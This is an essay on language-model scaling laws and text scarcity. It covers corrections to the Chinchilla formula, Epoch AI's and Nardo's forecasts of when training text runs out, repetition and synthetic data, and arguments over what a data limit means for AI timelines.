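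The formula's assumption that a shortage of text raises the loss by the same amount at every model size is also questionable. The 2020 law instead combines the shortages of text and parameters before applying an exponent, so the value of extra text depends on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law that combines this feature with the exponents of the 2022 formula. On a collection of runs called Farseer, the combined law cut the average error from 0.77 to 0.41 within the fitted range, and from 1.48 to 0.47 for models beyond it. For the most distant predictions, the error fell only from 2.46 to 2.32. The infinitely large model is more distant than any of these, so a difference of 0.025 is too small to be reliable in either direction.

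The refit does worse than the constants it replaced when checked against the actual Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla's measured loss on web pages was 3.5% below Gopher's, while the refit predicts a difference of 1.3% and the printed constants predict 2.8%. Chinchilla's other advantages may account for the rest of the measured difference, but the formula may also undervalue text at this scale. This does not make the old constants more credible, since they came from a calculation that stopped too early.

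### Other work that used the old constants

In their summary for Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues list earlier work that relied on the faulty constants and warn that many of the results may need revision. Four of the items concern the future of AI or the performance of coming models:

- nostalgebraist's post about the shortage of text.
- An estimate by Epoch AI researchers, known as the Direct Approach, of the most compute it could take to train a model able to replace human researchers.
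- An analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, also of Epoch AI, of how far developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run.
- An attempt by their colleague David Owen to predict benchmark scores from a model's size and training text.

The list also includes three technical papers. Sardana and Frankle had used the constants to work out the best model size when running costs are included. Faiz and colleagues had used them to weigh a model's loss against the carbon emissions of training it, and Corrêa and colleagues had used them to choose the size of a small open model called TeenyTinyLlama.

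The first two methods only give the best split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens, while the third predicts the loss for any combination of the two. Forecasters who wanted to study a model that was not compute-optimal therefore had to use the third method's formula, with its wrong constants.

### Two accounts of the error in the 2020 law

The 2022 law seems more reliable than the 2020 law it replaced, despite the questions raised by the refit. The two 2024 papers that traced the error in the 2020 law both support the 2022 law's recommendation of equal growth in parameters and tokens.

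Pearce and Song worked out how much it matters to leave out the embedding parameters, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. In DeepMind's family of models, the counts with and without them are related approximately by

total = non-embedding + 47,491 × (non-embedding)^(1/3).

By this formula, embeddings make up 83% of a model with 1 million other parameters, about half of one with 10 million, and under 5% of one with 1 billion. The non-embedding parameter count therefore rises faster than the total count as a model grows. A researcher who tracks only the non-embedding count in small models will conclude that the best model size grows very quickly with compute.

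This explanation works with either set of constants. The simulated 2020 study gives an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the originals. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

The same correction helps explain a disagreement about how quickly loss falls as compute (C) grows. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss falls as C^−0.057, with no floor. Under the refitted formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. When Pearce and Song analysed simulated small models using the 2020 method, they got an exponent of −0.069, close to Kaplan's.

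When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 set-up, the best ratio ranged from 8 to 1,536 tokens per parameter, depending on the compute budget. After all their corrections, which included the warm-up and training settings, it stayed between 14 and 16. Their corrected law, extrapolated about 23,000-fold to Chinchilla's budget, gives a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

The two accounts differ on how much the warm-up mattered. Pearce and Song could explain the published exponent of 0.73 without it. Porian and colleagues also tried to explain the raw exponent of 0.88, and their experiments were about a thousand times larger. They tuned their training settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio, but their checks suggest the effect was small. Pearce and Song's tiny models also support the finding that the learning-rate schedule was at most a minor cause.

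### Whether the ratio depends on the text or the network

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also holds up when the sizes of DeepMind's models are recalculated. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the model sizes listed in the 2022 paper differ from those implied by the models' listed dimensions, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the fit with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. For every tenfold increase in compute, the best ratio fell by about 1.2 tokens per parameter with the sizes DeepMind listed, and by only 0.6 with sizes from the standard formula for counting parameters.

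Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the model sizes on purpose. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters was more harmful, because it changes small models much more than large ones. When they subtracted about 40 million parameters from every model, the fitted α fell to 0.199, which implies that the best model size grows roughly as C^0.65, an error similar to the one in the 2020 law. The test shows that the ratio is robust to errors in DeepMind's model sizes, but not whether it would be the same for other text or other networks.

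The evidence on text is mixed. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found an exponent for model size of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages shared on Reddit. They attributed this to the quality of the text and concluded that better text favours larger models. If they are right, a thousandfold increase in compute at that exponent would reduce the best ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to about 7, so a developer with good text would need much less of it.

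Porian and colleagues studied the same collection and got 0.518. They suspect that DeepSeek's models saw some of the text repeatedly, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens. They also disagree with the MiniCPM team, who found a best ratio well above 20 for their small language models and credited improvements in model design since 2022. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still got a result close to DeepMind's.

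Such disagreements are hard to settle from published papers. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training set-up and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to replicate them. The choice of runs also affects the conclusions. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that the 2022 formula, when fitted only to runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters, explained on average 78% of the variation in runs with other ratios, while the 2020 formula explained 50%. A team that trains only near 20 tokens per parameter therefore learns relatively little about what happens when text is scarce.

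The best ratio of data to parameters depends on the type of network, and differs between mixtures of experts and dense models. Porian and colleagues cite a study of multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, in which the best size grew only as C^0.35. At that rate, a thousand times the compute would require about 90 times the data but only 11 times the parameters. Equal growth is a finding about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, and even for them the ratio is uncertain at large scale. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit, so the compute-optimal amount of text at 10²⁶ FLOP could be anywhere from 8 trillion to 26 trillion tokens.

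## Forecasts of when text would run out

Even the low end of that range, 8 trillion tokens, is more than twice the 3.2 trillion that nostalgebraist had counted. To put a date on the shortage, forecasters compared an estimate of all usable text with a projection of how fast training sets were growing. If the largest training set holds D₀ tokens today and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a stock of S tokens after

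log(S/D₀) / log(g) years.

The date when text runs out depends on the logarithm of the stock. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger lasts only 2.6 years longer. "Running out" means that a single training run uses all the suitable text there is. Later runs can reuse that text but can't use more.

### Nardo's two dates

In September 2022, Nardo took the sizes and token counts of 45 language models published since January 2018 and fitted straight lines to their logarithms. With T as the number of years since 1 January 2018, the lines are

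log₁₀(N × D) = 0.834T + 18.4

log₁₀ D = 0.356T + 9.88.

According to the second line, training sets grew about 2.3-fold a year. The line reaches 3.2 trillion (logarithm 12.505) at T = 7.37, or May 2025.

For the other date, Nardo assumed that compute would keep growing at the old rate but that developers would follow the 2022 law from April 2022. The best split under the loss formula is log₁₀ D = 0.54 × log₁₀(N × D) − 0.123. Substituting the compute trend gives

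log₁₀ D = 0.54 × (0.834T + 18.4) − 0.123 = 0.450T + 9.81.

This line reaches 12.505 at T = 5.99, or December 2023. From then on, Nardo kept D at the cap and put all further growth in compute into parameters. The 2022 law would at first have made models smaller, but it would also have used up the text sooner, so models would have had to start growing quickly again earlier.

The December 2023 date relies on the faulty loss formula, which implies about 41 tokens per parameter when the line reaches the cap. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter and the same compute trend, developers would have reached the cap in May 2024.

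A regression over 45 models also describes a typical model rather than the largest. The fitted line gives about 245 billion tokens for March 2022, when DeepMind had already trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion. A leading developer would therefore have reached 3.2 trillion tokens well before the trend did. The cap was the more serious weakness because it covered only text that developers had already collected and described.

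### The forecast of November 2022

Two months later, researchers at Epoch AI tried to estimate how much text exists, including text that nobody had yet collected for training. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, treated high-quality text, low-quality text and images as separate stocks. High-quality text meant books, scientific papers, code and the better web pages. Low-quality text covered the rest of what people write online, and they built five rough models of it:

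- **Recorded words.** Each person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day, and digital devices record between 0.5% and 50% of them.
- **Internet users.** Each user writes 10,000 to 100,000 words a year.
- **Popular platforms.** YouTube, Twitter and blogs together make up 5% to 40% of the internet's text.
- **Indexed websites.** Search engines cover tens of billions of sites with 500 to 50,000 words each, which makes 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words.
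- **Common Crawl.** This public archive of web pages gains 8 trillion to 44 trillion words a year.

The hundredfold range for indexed websites gives an idea of how uncertain these inputs were.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimated that high-quality text included 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words of books, 0.6 to 1 trillion words of scientific papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words of code. The upper figure for scientific papers assumes 170 million of them, at about 6,000 words each. The three sources together were assumed to make up 30% to 50% of all high-quality text, as they did in the training sets of the time. Dividing their combined total by those shares gives 3 trillion to 23 trillion words. Epoch AI later described the estimate as about 10 trillion tokens, or three times nostalgebraist's inventory.

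For images, they counted one picture per second of suitable YouTube video and added the photos that people share on social networks. After adjusting for photos shared more than once, they estimated the number of shared photos at 170 billion to 1 trillion a year.

Villalobos and colleagues then projected demand in two ways. One projection extended the past growth of training sets. The other used the expected growth of compute to calculate how much data a compute-optimal model would need. The table gives the median year in which demand reaches each stock, with 90% intervals.

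| Stock | Projected from past dataset growth | Projected from compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037–2062) | 2038 (2032–2049) |

The announcement *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022) warned that running out of data might slow progress in machine learning. The paper added that better data efficiency could prevent this.

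The date for high-quality text attracted the most attention. Its interval was only about two years wide, because demand was growing so fast that even a large uncertainty about the stock made little difference to the date. But the interval was only valid if the division between high and low quality was right. If developers could make good training text out of ordinary web pages, the relevant stock would be much larger than 10 trillion tokens.

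### The revision of June 2024

By 2024, developers had learned to do this. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues dropped the division and estimated a single stock, the public text written by people that is good enough for training. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the number of web pages that search engines cover. Google's index served as the measure, at about 250 billion pages.
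2. Multiply by the text on each page, about 7,000 bytes, and divide by four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each input, the team got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
3. Keep the usable part. Filtering experiments suggested that developers could train on 10% to 40% of the web text left after removing duplicates without losing much performance.
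4. Adjust for repetition, since a model can learn from the same text more than once. Experiments implied that this could multiply the value of the text by 3 to 15, but the higher figures required impractical amounts of training, so the team stopped at 5.

The estimated effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. As a rough check, 510 trillion tokens times 20% times 3 is 306 trillion.

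Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the supply of text from how much internet users write. They estimated that users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and about 3,100 trillion in total over the years. That total includes pages that search engines can't reach, so they treated it as an upper bound.

"Will we run out of data?" found that training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across about 80 language models published from 2010 to 2024. The largest then held around 10 trillion tokens, so at that rate a developer would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion after 3.9 years. Combining this projection with one based on compute, the paper gave an 80% chance that developers would fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Training a compute-optimal model on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

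Epoch AI's summary of *Will we run out of data?* attributes the change since 2022 to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages proved better training material than hand-picked collections, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Counting repeated use of the same text in training raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these changes increased the estimated stock about thirtyfold, from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, that increase accounts for nearly all of the four-year shift in the forecast date, from 2024 to 2028.

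Nardo's equations give a similar answer with the new stock of 300 trillion tokens. Developers who follow the 2022 law would run out of text in May 2028 instead of December 2023, and those who follow the older trend would run out in late 2030. Nardo and Epoch AI therefore agreed fairly closely on how fast demand would grow, and most of the error in the early dates came from the estimates of supply.

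The revised date also depends on how heavily developers overtrain. Epoch AI calculated that training on five times the compute-optimal amount of text would bring the date forward to 2027, and training on 100 times that amount would bring it forward to 2025. Llama 3 70B was trained on about ten times the compute-optimal amount. In a simple model of revenue and running costs, overtraining by as much as 100 times could be profitable if demand for AI was strong enough. The date therefore depends partly on business decisions, since choosing to sell a smaller model can lead a developer to use up the text sooner.

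### How much a second reading is worth

The adjustment for repetition comes from experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). Until then, most developers of large language models had trained for a single pass over their data, or epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing text at all. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over web text.

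One set of runs kept the model and the total training length fixed and varied how much of the text was new. For example, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was always trained on 178 billion tokens in total. With four passes over 44 billion different tokens, its loss on unseen text ended only 0.5% higher than with one pass over 178 billion. With 44 passes over 4 billion tokens, it did much worse, and its loss began to rise during training. The pattern was similar on a noisier collection of web pages.

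To describe the decline, they replaced the D in the 2022 loss formula with an effective amount of text, D′. If a collection has U different tokens and the model repeats it R times after the first pass, then

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

The constant R*, fitted at about 15, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The figures below are calculated from the formula.

| Passes | Worth in new text | Value of one more pass, compared with new text |
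|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times the collection | 91% |
| 4 | 3.7 times | 79% |
| 8 | 6.6 times | 61% |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 36% |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 7% |
| Unlimited | 16 times | 0% |

Repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four passes. The benefit of further repetition falls quickly after about 16 passes and is almost gone by 40. Under this formula, a collection is never worth more than 16 times its size in new text, however often it is repeated.

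Four passes over the data would have largely removed the shortage that nostalgebraist described. They make 3.2 trillion tokens worth about 11.9 trillion, slightly more than the 10.8 trillion that a model of PaLM's size needs. But they would have delayed Nardo's two dates by only 1.3 and 1.6 years, because demand was growing fast.

Repeating text also changes the best way to split compute between parameters and training. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when text is scarce, extra parameters lose their value faster than extra passes. They tested this with 25 billion different tokens and a budget of 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The optimum was 8.67 billion parameters and 7.1 passes under the 2022 law, and 6.34 billion parameters and 9.7 passes under their own. The smaller model ended with a loss of 2.359, compared with 2.376 for the larger one. Nardo had assumed that developers would put all their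 extra compute into parameters once text ran out, but by this result they should put somewhat more of it into passes.

The limit on useful passes varies. With only 100 million unique tokens, the best results came from 20 to 60 times as many passes and parameters as the single-pass optimum, at about 7,000 times the compute. Muennighoff and colleagues note that about this much text, a tiny amount by the standards of English, remains after filtering in languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. In this sense, text had already run out for most languages.

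*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* also tested computer code as a substitute for scarce text. For a model with 4.2 billion parameters, Python could replace up to half of the 84 billion training tokens without lowering the average score on 19 language tasks. Beyond half, scores fell quickly. The paper's 2025 journal version cites later work that successfully repeated text in training runs of trillions of tokens, far longer than the original experiments. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), developers now routinely train on the same text several times because good text is often scarce.

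### Fixed text and unlimited compute

The repetition experiments used standard training settings, chosen for models that see each text once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much more a developer could get from a fixed collection of text by changing the settings, with no limit on compute. They expected the question to become more relevant because each year web text grows by about 3% and training compute quadruples.

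They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, adding parameters or passes over the data helped at first and then made the loss worse, because the models began to memorise their training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such failures but left most of them out of their fit, so their formula wrongly predicts that more passes never do harm. They suspected that better settings would prevent the problem.

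Kim and colleagues confirmed this by increasing weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters toward zero. The best value for their largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models kept improving. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models, improved results further.

| Method with 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Text the standard method would need |
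|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Ensembles of unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble the team trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had the same effect as 3.75 times as much text. A single model of 300 million parameters, trained on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of that ensemble's advantage.

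These gains require far more parameters than usual. Under the 2022 law, a model trained on 200 million tokens should have 10 million parameters, and the five models together have 700 times that number. At the same ratio, a developer with 15 trillion tokens would need over 500 trillion parameters, hundreds of times as many as Kimi K2 or Kimi K3 has. The experiments also stopped at 1.6 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of a leading training set. Kim and colleagues found similar gains at every size they tested and predict that the gains will persist, but describe the fits behind that prediction as noisy.

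In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, slightly better than the 39.2% of a single model trained on 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from processing less text between adjustments to the model, which raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get that improvement, so the figure probably overstates the ensemble's advantage.

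### What developers have used since

The early exhaustion dates have passed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens in July 2024, after Nardo's December 2023 date and before the May 2025 one. This was far above the cap and 2.7 times what the faster of Nardo's two lines projected for that month without a cap. Nardo therefore underestimated both the supply of text and how much of it the leading developers would use.

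The 2022 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues was more accurate about demand for text than about supply. They expected training sets to reach 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and the largest sets that year were about that size or somewhat larger. But there was much more text worth using than they had forecast.

If training sets grew 2.4-fold from 10 trillion tokens, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025. Alibaba reported more than that for Qwen3 in April, about 36 trillion, while Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2 in July, no more than Meta had used a year earlier. Qwen3's total is about an eighth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion, and part of it was text that other models had generated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally not disclosed the size of their recent training sets, so outsiders cannot check whether theirs are larger.

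Training compute provides an indirect check on these forecasts. A compute-optimal dense model with Grok 3's estimated budget of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train on about 39 trillion tokens. Using the full stock of text would take about 109 times that budget. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 3's release in February 2025, a developer would reach that level around the start of 2028, close to Epoch AI's median. But growth became less regular in 2025, which points to a later date.

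The forecast that, with heavy overtraining, the full stock of text would be used in 2025 did not come true in any disclosed run, though such a run would have been possible. A model of 150 billion parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens has 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the compute-optimal ratio. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. If a developer had that much compute in 2025 and chose to spend it differently, the supply of text did not determine the size of its training run.

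The 2024 forecast is still unresolved because its median is two years away and its range extends to 2032. It will also become harder to test, because the total token count of a training set that contains repeated and generated text doesn't measure how much human writing went into it.

### Text written by models

When Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024, Epoch AI considered AI-generated text unproven except in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Since then, developers have widely adopted one form of it. They have a language model rewrite existing documents, for example turning a rambling web page into something like an encyclopedia article, and train on both the rewrites and the originals. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes organisations using substantial compute to produce such collections and cites work by Moonshot's Kimi team and xAI.

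How well synthetic data works depends on the mixture. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares over 1,000 models trained on web text, rewritten text, generated textbooks and combinations of them. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and generated textbooks alone gave clearly worse results in many subjects.

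The same experiments address the worry about model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually drift away from real language. Rewritten text caused no such decline at the scales considered, but mixtures with generated textbooks showed some signs of it. The experiments covered only one round of generation. If web pages increasingly consist of text from earlier models, developers will be training on text that has been through many rounds, and they won't always know which text came from a person.

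Evidence suggests that rewriting does more than transfer knowledge from a stronger model, so it may help developers at the frontier as well as those behind. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a model of 3 billion parameters, trained on rewrites of a fixed collection of 5 billion tokens, surpassed the model that had written them. Kim and colleagues found something similar with a model of 300 million parameters. They trained a new model of the same size on the original text mixed with the first model's output, and it did better than the first model.

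Rewriting a document can present its facts in more ways, which may help a model learn them from fewer documents, but it can't reliably add facts that neither the document nor the rewriting model contains. Rewriting therefore extends the supply of human text, much as repetition does, but still depends on it. The experiments don't yet show how much it can help at the scale of trillions of tokens.

### Images, private messages and the right to use text

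Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds images equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and video equivalent to 1,350 trillion, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. Together that is more than three times the raw text on the indexed web. But a second of video may teach a language model much less than 30 tokens of good prose. They cite experiments in which training on an even mix of text and another kind of data helped with both, but nobody had measured how much text a given amount of video can replace.

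Private text is another large reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. They left this text out of their main forecast because using all of it would delay the date when text runs out by only about a year and a half, competing companies control different parts of it, and training on it would violate the privacy of people who never expected companies to train AI on their messages.

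Their estimate of public text has the opposite problem, because it counts pages that a search engine can find whether or not developers may train on them. Publishers can block the programs that collect pages, demand payment or sue. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, losing half the stock would bring forward the date when all of it is in use by only about ten months. The loss could matter more in some fields, because the owners of books, news archives and scientific papers have the most reason to charge for them, and generic web pages are a poor substitute.

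### Running out of text and slowing down

A developer who has used all the text can still train a larger model on it. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring the same gains as scaling up compute-optimal training by as much as 100 times, after which progress would level off. The loss formula gives a similar figure. In a compute-optimal model, the parameter term is β/α times the data term, so making the model infinitely large divides the loss above the floor by 1 + β/α. Reaching that loss with unlimited text would take about 50 times the original compute under DeepMind's constants and 56 times under the refit.

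At fivefold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes about two and a half years. The gains would shrink over that time, because the first tenfold increase in parameters removes slightly more than half of the parameter term and the second removes only about a quarter of the original term. The formula is least reliable for very large models trained on little text, but it suggests that progress would fade over several years rather than stop in the year the text runs out.

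Better algorithms might compensate even for that. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, roughly as fast as training sets were growing. Some of this improvement comes from learning more from each token, but the researchers don't know how much. They concluded that developers would probably overcome the shortage, although their 2022 paper had called data the likely main bottleneck. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI systems.

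Reinforcement learning can partly substitute for more human text, but the forecasts hardly considered it. The model attempts a task many times, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed, so the model learns from its own work. This requires checking each result, which is easy for a mathematical answer or a computer program but hard for an essay or a business plan. It also works best on a model that has already learned a great deal from text.

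By 2025, companies had adopted reasoning training, which uses compute for practice on tasks rather than for training on text. When a developer shifts compute to this practice, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, its demand for text grows more slowly and the available text would run out later, while its models may improve as fast as before. A training set that stops growing is therefore not, by itself, evidence that text has run out or that capabilities have slowed.

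## Arguments over whether a data limit shortens or lengthens timelines

Forecasters who agreed on when text would run out could still disagree about what that meant for timelines. A shortage could delay advanced AI, or researchers could learn from it where the largest improvements were still to be found. Nardo's report of September 2022, produced in a six-hour work trial, lists eight ways the DeepMind paper might change a forecast. The table follows Nardo's order of confidence, from most to least certain.

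| Proposed effect | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Text runs out sooner | Later growth goes into parameters |
| Tasks with plenty of data are solved before tasks with little | The order in which abilities arrive |
| Holders of private data gain an advantage | Who leads |
| Language models learn regularities and do more than memorise | How to interpret their abilities |
| Developers can improve models at once by rebalancing them | Shorter timelines |
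| The 2022 law predicts higher losses than the 2020 law | Perhaps longer timelines |
| Biological anchors give new dates | Longer if the anchor is brain size, shorter if it is human data |
| Researchers have room to make models learn more from each token | Shorter timelines |

The four effects that bear directly on dates are the four in which Nardo had least confidence.

The simplest argument concerns rebalancing model size and training data. Developers could apply the 2022 scaling law without new chips or new ideas, and at Gopher's scale it cut the compute needed by a factor of three to four. With compute growing fivefold a year, that is a one-time gain equal to eight to ten months of growth.

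A possible reason for longer timelines is that the 2022 loss formula gives a higher loss than the 2020 formula for most model sizes and amounts of text, which makes progress look harder. Nardo questioned this comparison because the 2020 formula lets the loss fall to zero as models and training sets grow, although no model can predict text perfectly. Losses under the two formulas are also not comparable, so the difference between them can't be used to estimate dates.

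Nardo's argument about memorising is weak, though little here depends on it. Under the 2022 law, the best model's parameter count doubles when the amount of text doubles, as it would if the model only memorised. Nardo relied on the law's lower number of parameters per token, but that doesn't settle whether a model memorises unless we know how much text a parameter can store.

### The data-efficiency argument

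The effect that Nardo ranked last rests on a comparison with people:

1. Under the 2020 law, language models were mainly short of parameters. The human brain has far more connections than any model of the time had parameters, so biology gave no reason to think a capable system could manage with fewer.
2. Under the 2022 law, the models were mainly short of text.
3. People learn language from far less text than models do, so a more efficient way of learning must exist.
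4. Researchers therefore have known room for improvement in the very thing that holds models back. Forecasters should expect them to use some of it, which brings advanced AI closer.

People already knew in 2020 that GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person reads. The DeepMind paper could change estimates of how much closing that gap would help, and the loss formulas allow a rough check. The table shows how far Gopher's predicted loss would fall if it learned as much from each token as it now does from ten, and how far it would fall if it had unlimited parameters instead. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

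| Change to Gopher | 2020 formula | 2022 formula, as printed | 2022 formula, refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token counts as ten | 0.103 | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| Unlimited parameters | 0.106 | 0.052 | 0.050 |

A tenfold gain in data efficiency was already worth about as much as unlimited parameters under the 2020 formula, and it is worth 1.5 to 2.3 times as much under the 2022 formula. The 2022 paper strengthened the argument, but a forecaster could have made most of it in 2020.

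Felix Hofstätter, who commented on Nardo's report, thought a data limit might instead lengthen timelines. If text ran out soon, progress would depend more on new ideas from researchers. Compute was likely to keep growing for some years, but nobody could be sure that researchers would keep having the necessary ideas.

Nardo replied by comparing language models to a woman running a marathon. She passes the halfway point after an hour and a half, and a friend guesses that she will finish in four hours. The friend then learns that her shoelaces have been untied the whole way. The friend should lower the estimate, because her time so far is more impressive than it looked and she may stop to tie them. If the friend didn't know her halfway time, news of the untied laces should instead suggest a slower race. Language models had already done impressively well while learning inefficiently, so Nardo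 expected more of them once somebody fixed the inefficiency.

A commenter called Paradiddle answered that people know how to tie shoelaces, but nobody knew how to make a language model learn as efficiently as a person, and that a research programme can stagnate for years for lack of a crucial insight. Matt Goldenberg objected that the DeepMind result was evidence that large improvements existed, but also meant that one fewer was left to find. Whether to expect further improvements depends on how many one thought there were to begin with.

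Later research gives Goldenberg's point some support. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of efficiency gains, extrapolated to training runs of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, to two changes. One is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and the other is the move from the 2020 balance of parameters and text to the 2022 one. Most of the other innovations tested had small effects, adding up to less than a tenfold gain. If large gains are that rare, finding one is weak evidence that another will follow soon.

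### A dead end or a capability gain

jacob_cannell began from the same gap between people and models and reached a much gloomier conclusion about the technology. In his comment on Nardo's report, he wrote that the current recipe for language models would not scale to general intelligence, because it needed far too much data. This is compatible with Nardo's argument. cannell was judging the recipe of 2022, while Nardo was guessing at what would replace it. Their views lead to different timelines only if one adds an assumption about how soon a replacement arrives.

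porby (2022), in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, supplied such an assumption. porby, a pseudonymous writer with a median date of about 2030 for general AI, saw the DeepMind paper as "an acceleration along a more productive direction, not a limit." Few researchers had worked on datasets or data efficiency before, because they could get interesting results without doing so. Now that they had a reason, porby expected at least one large model to make progress on the problem by the end of 2022, and practically all new leading models to include a technique aimed at it by the end of 2023. The candidates included training on all of YouTube, adjusting training schedules to get more from limited text, concentrating on reasoning, and simply paying for more data. porby then asked readers whether the field would still regard data in 2025 as an obstacle with no promising way round it.

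By 2025, developers could keep improving models despite the data limit, because they were training on rewritten text and using reasoning training, which did not require more web pages. GPT-4, which OpenAI released six months after porby's post, may have been an early sign that the limit would not hold. If the rumours about its design and Epoch AI's estimate of its compute are both right, it trained on about 13 trillion tokens, some of them perhaps repeats, which is four times the 3.2 trillion that nostalgebraist had counted.

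The forecast for the end of 2023 is harder to check because the leading companies kept their methods secret. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that nearly all the researchers he talked to at the big laboratories were confident of getting models to improve by training on their own attempts, a method called self-play. They told him there were many easy things to try but would not give details. This is some evidence against Paradiddle, since people closer to the work thought they knew where to start, but outsiders can't easily judge the researchers' confidence without those details.

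porby was right that developers would find ways round the data limit, but the shortage still had an effect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited text had already reduced the gains from scaling up pre-training, the initial training on text. On this account, progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, and reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

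cannell's claim is difficult to score, because developers have changed the recipe since he made it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay on Patel's site, does weaken the step from inefficient learning to limited usefulness. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would run out of life first. A company can put a model through that training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. This works for common tasks that a developer can prepare a model for in advance. It is less help in jobs that regularly throw up problems unlike anything in the training data.

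### How much more efficiently models learn now

The same essay estimates that a person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as many and perhaps close to a million times. According to the essay, training methods have probably done little to narrow this gap, and most of the improvement in models has come from more and better data.

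*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) supports this with a small-scale experiment. Researchers took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed to reach the same benchmark results by a factor of 12, while the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) makes the same claim based on experience in the field.

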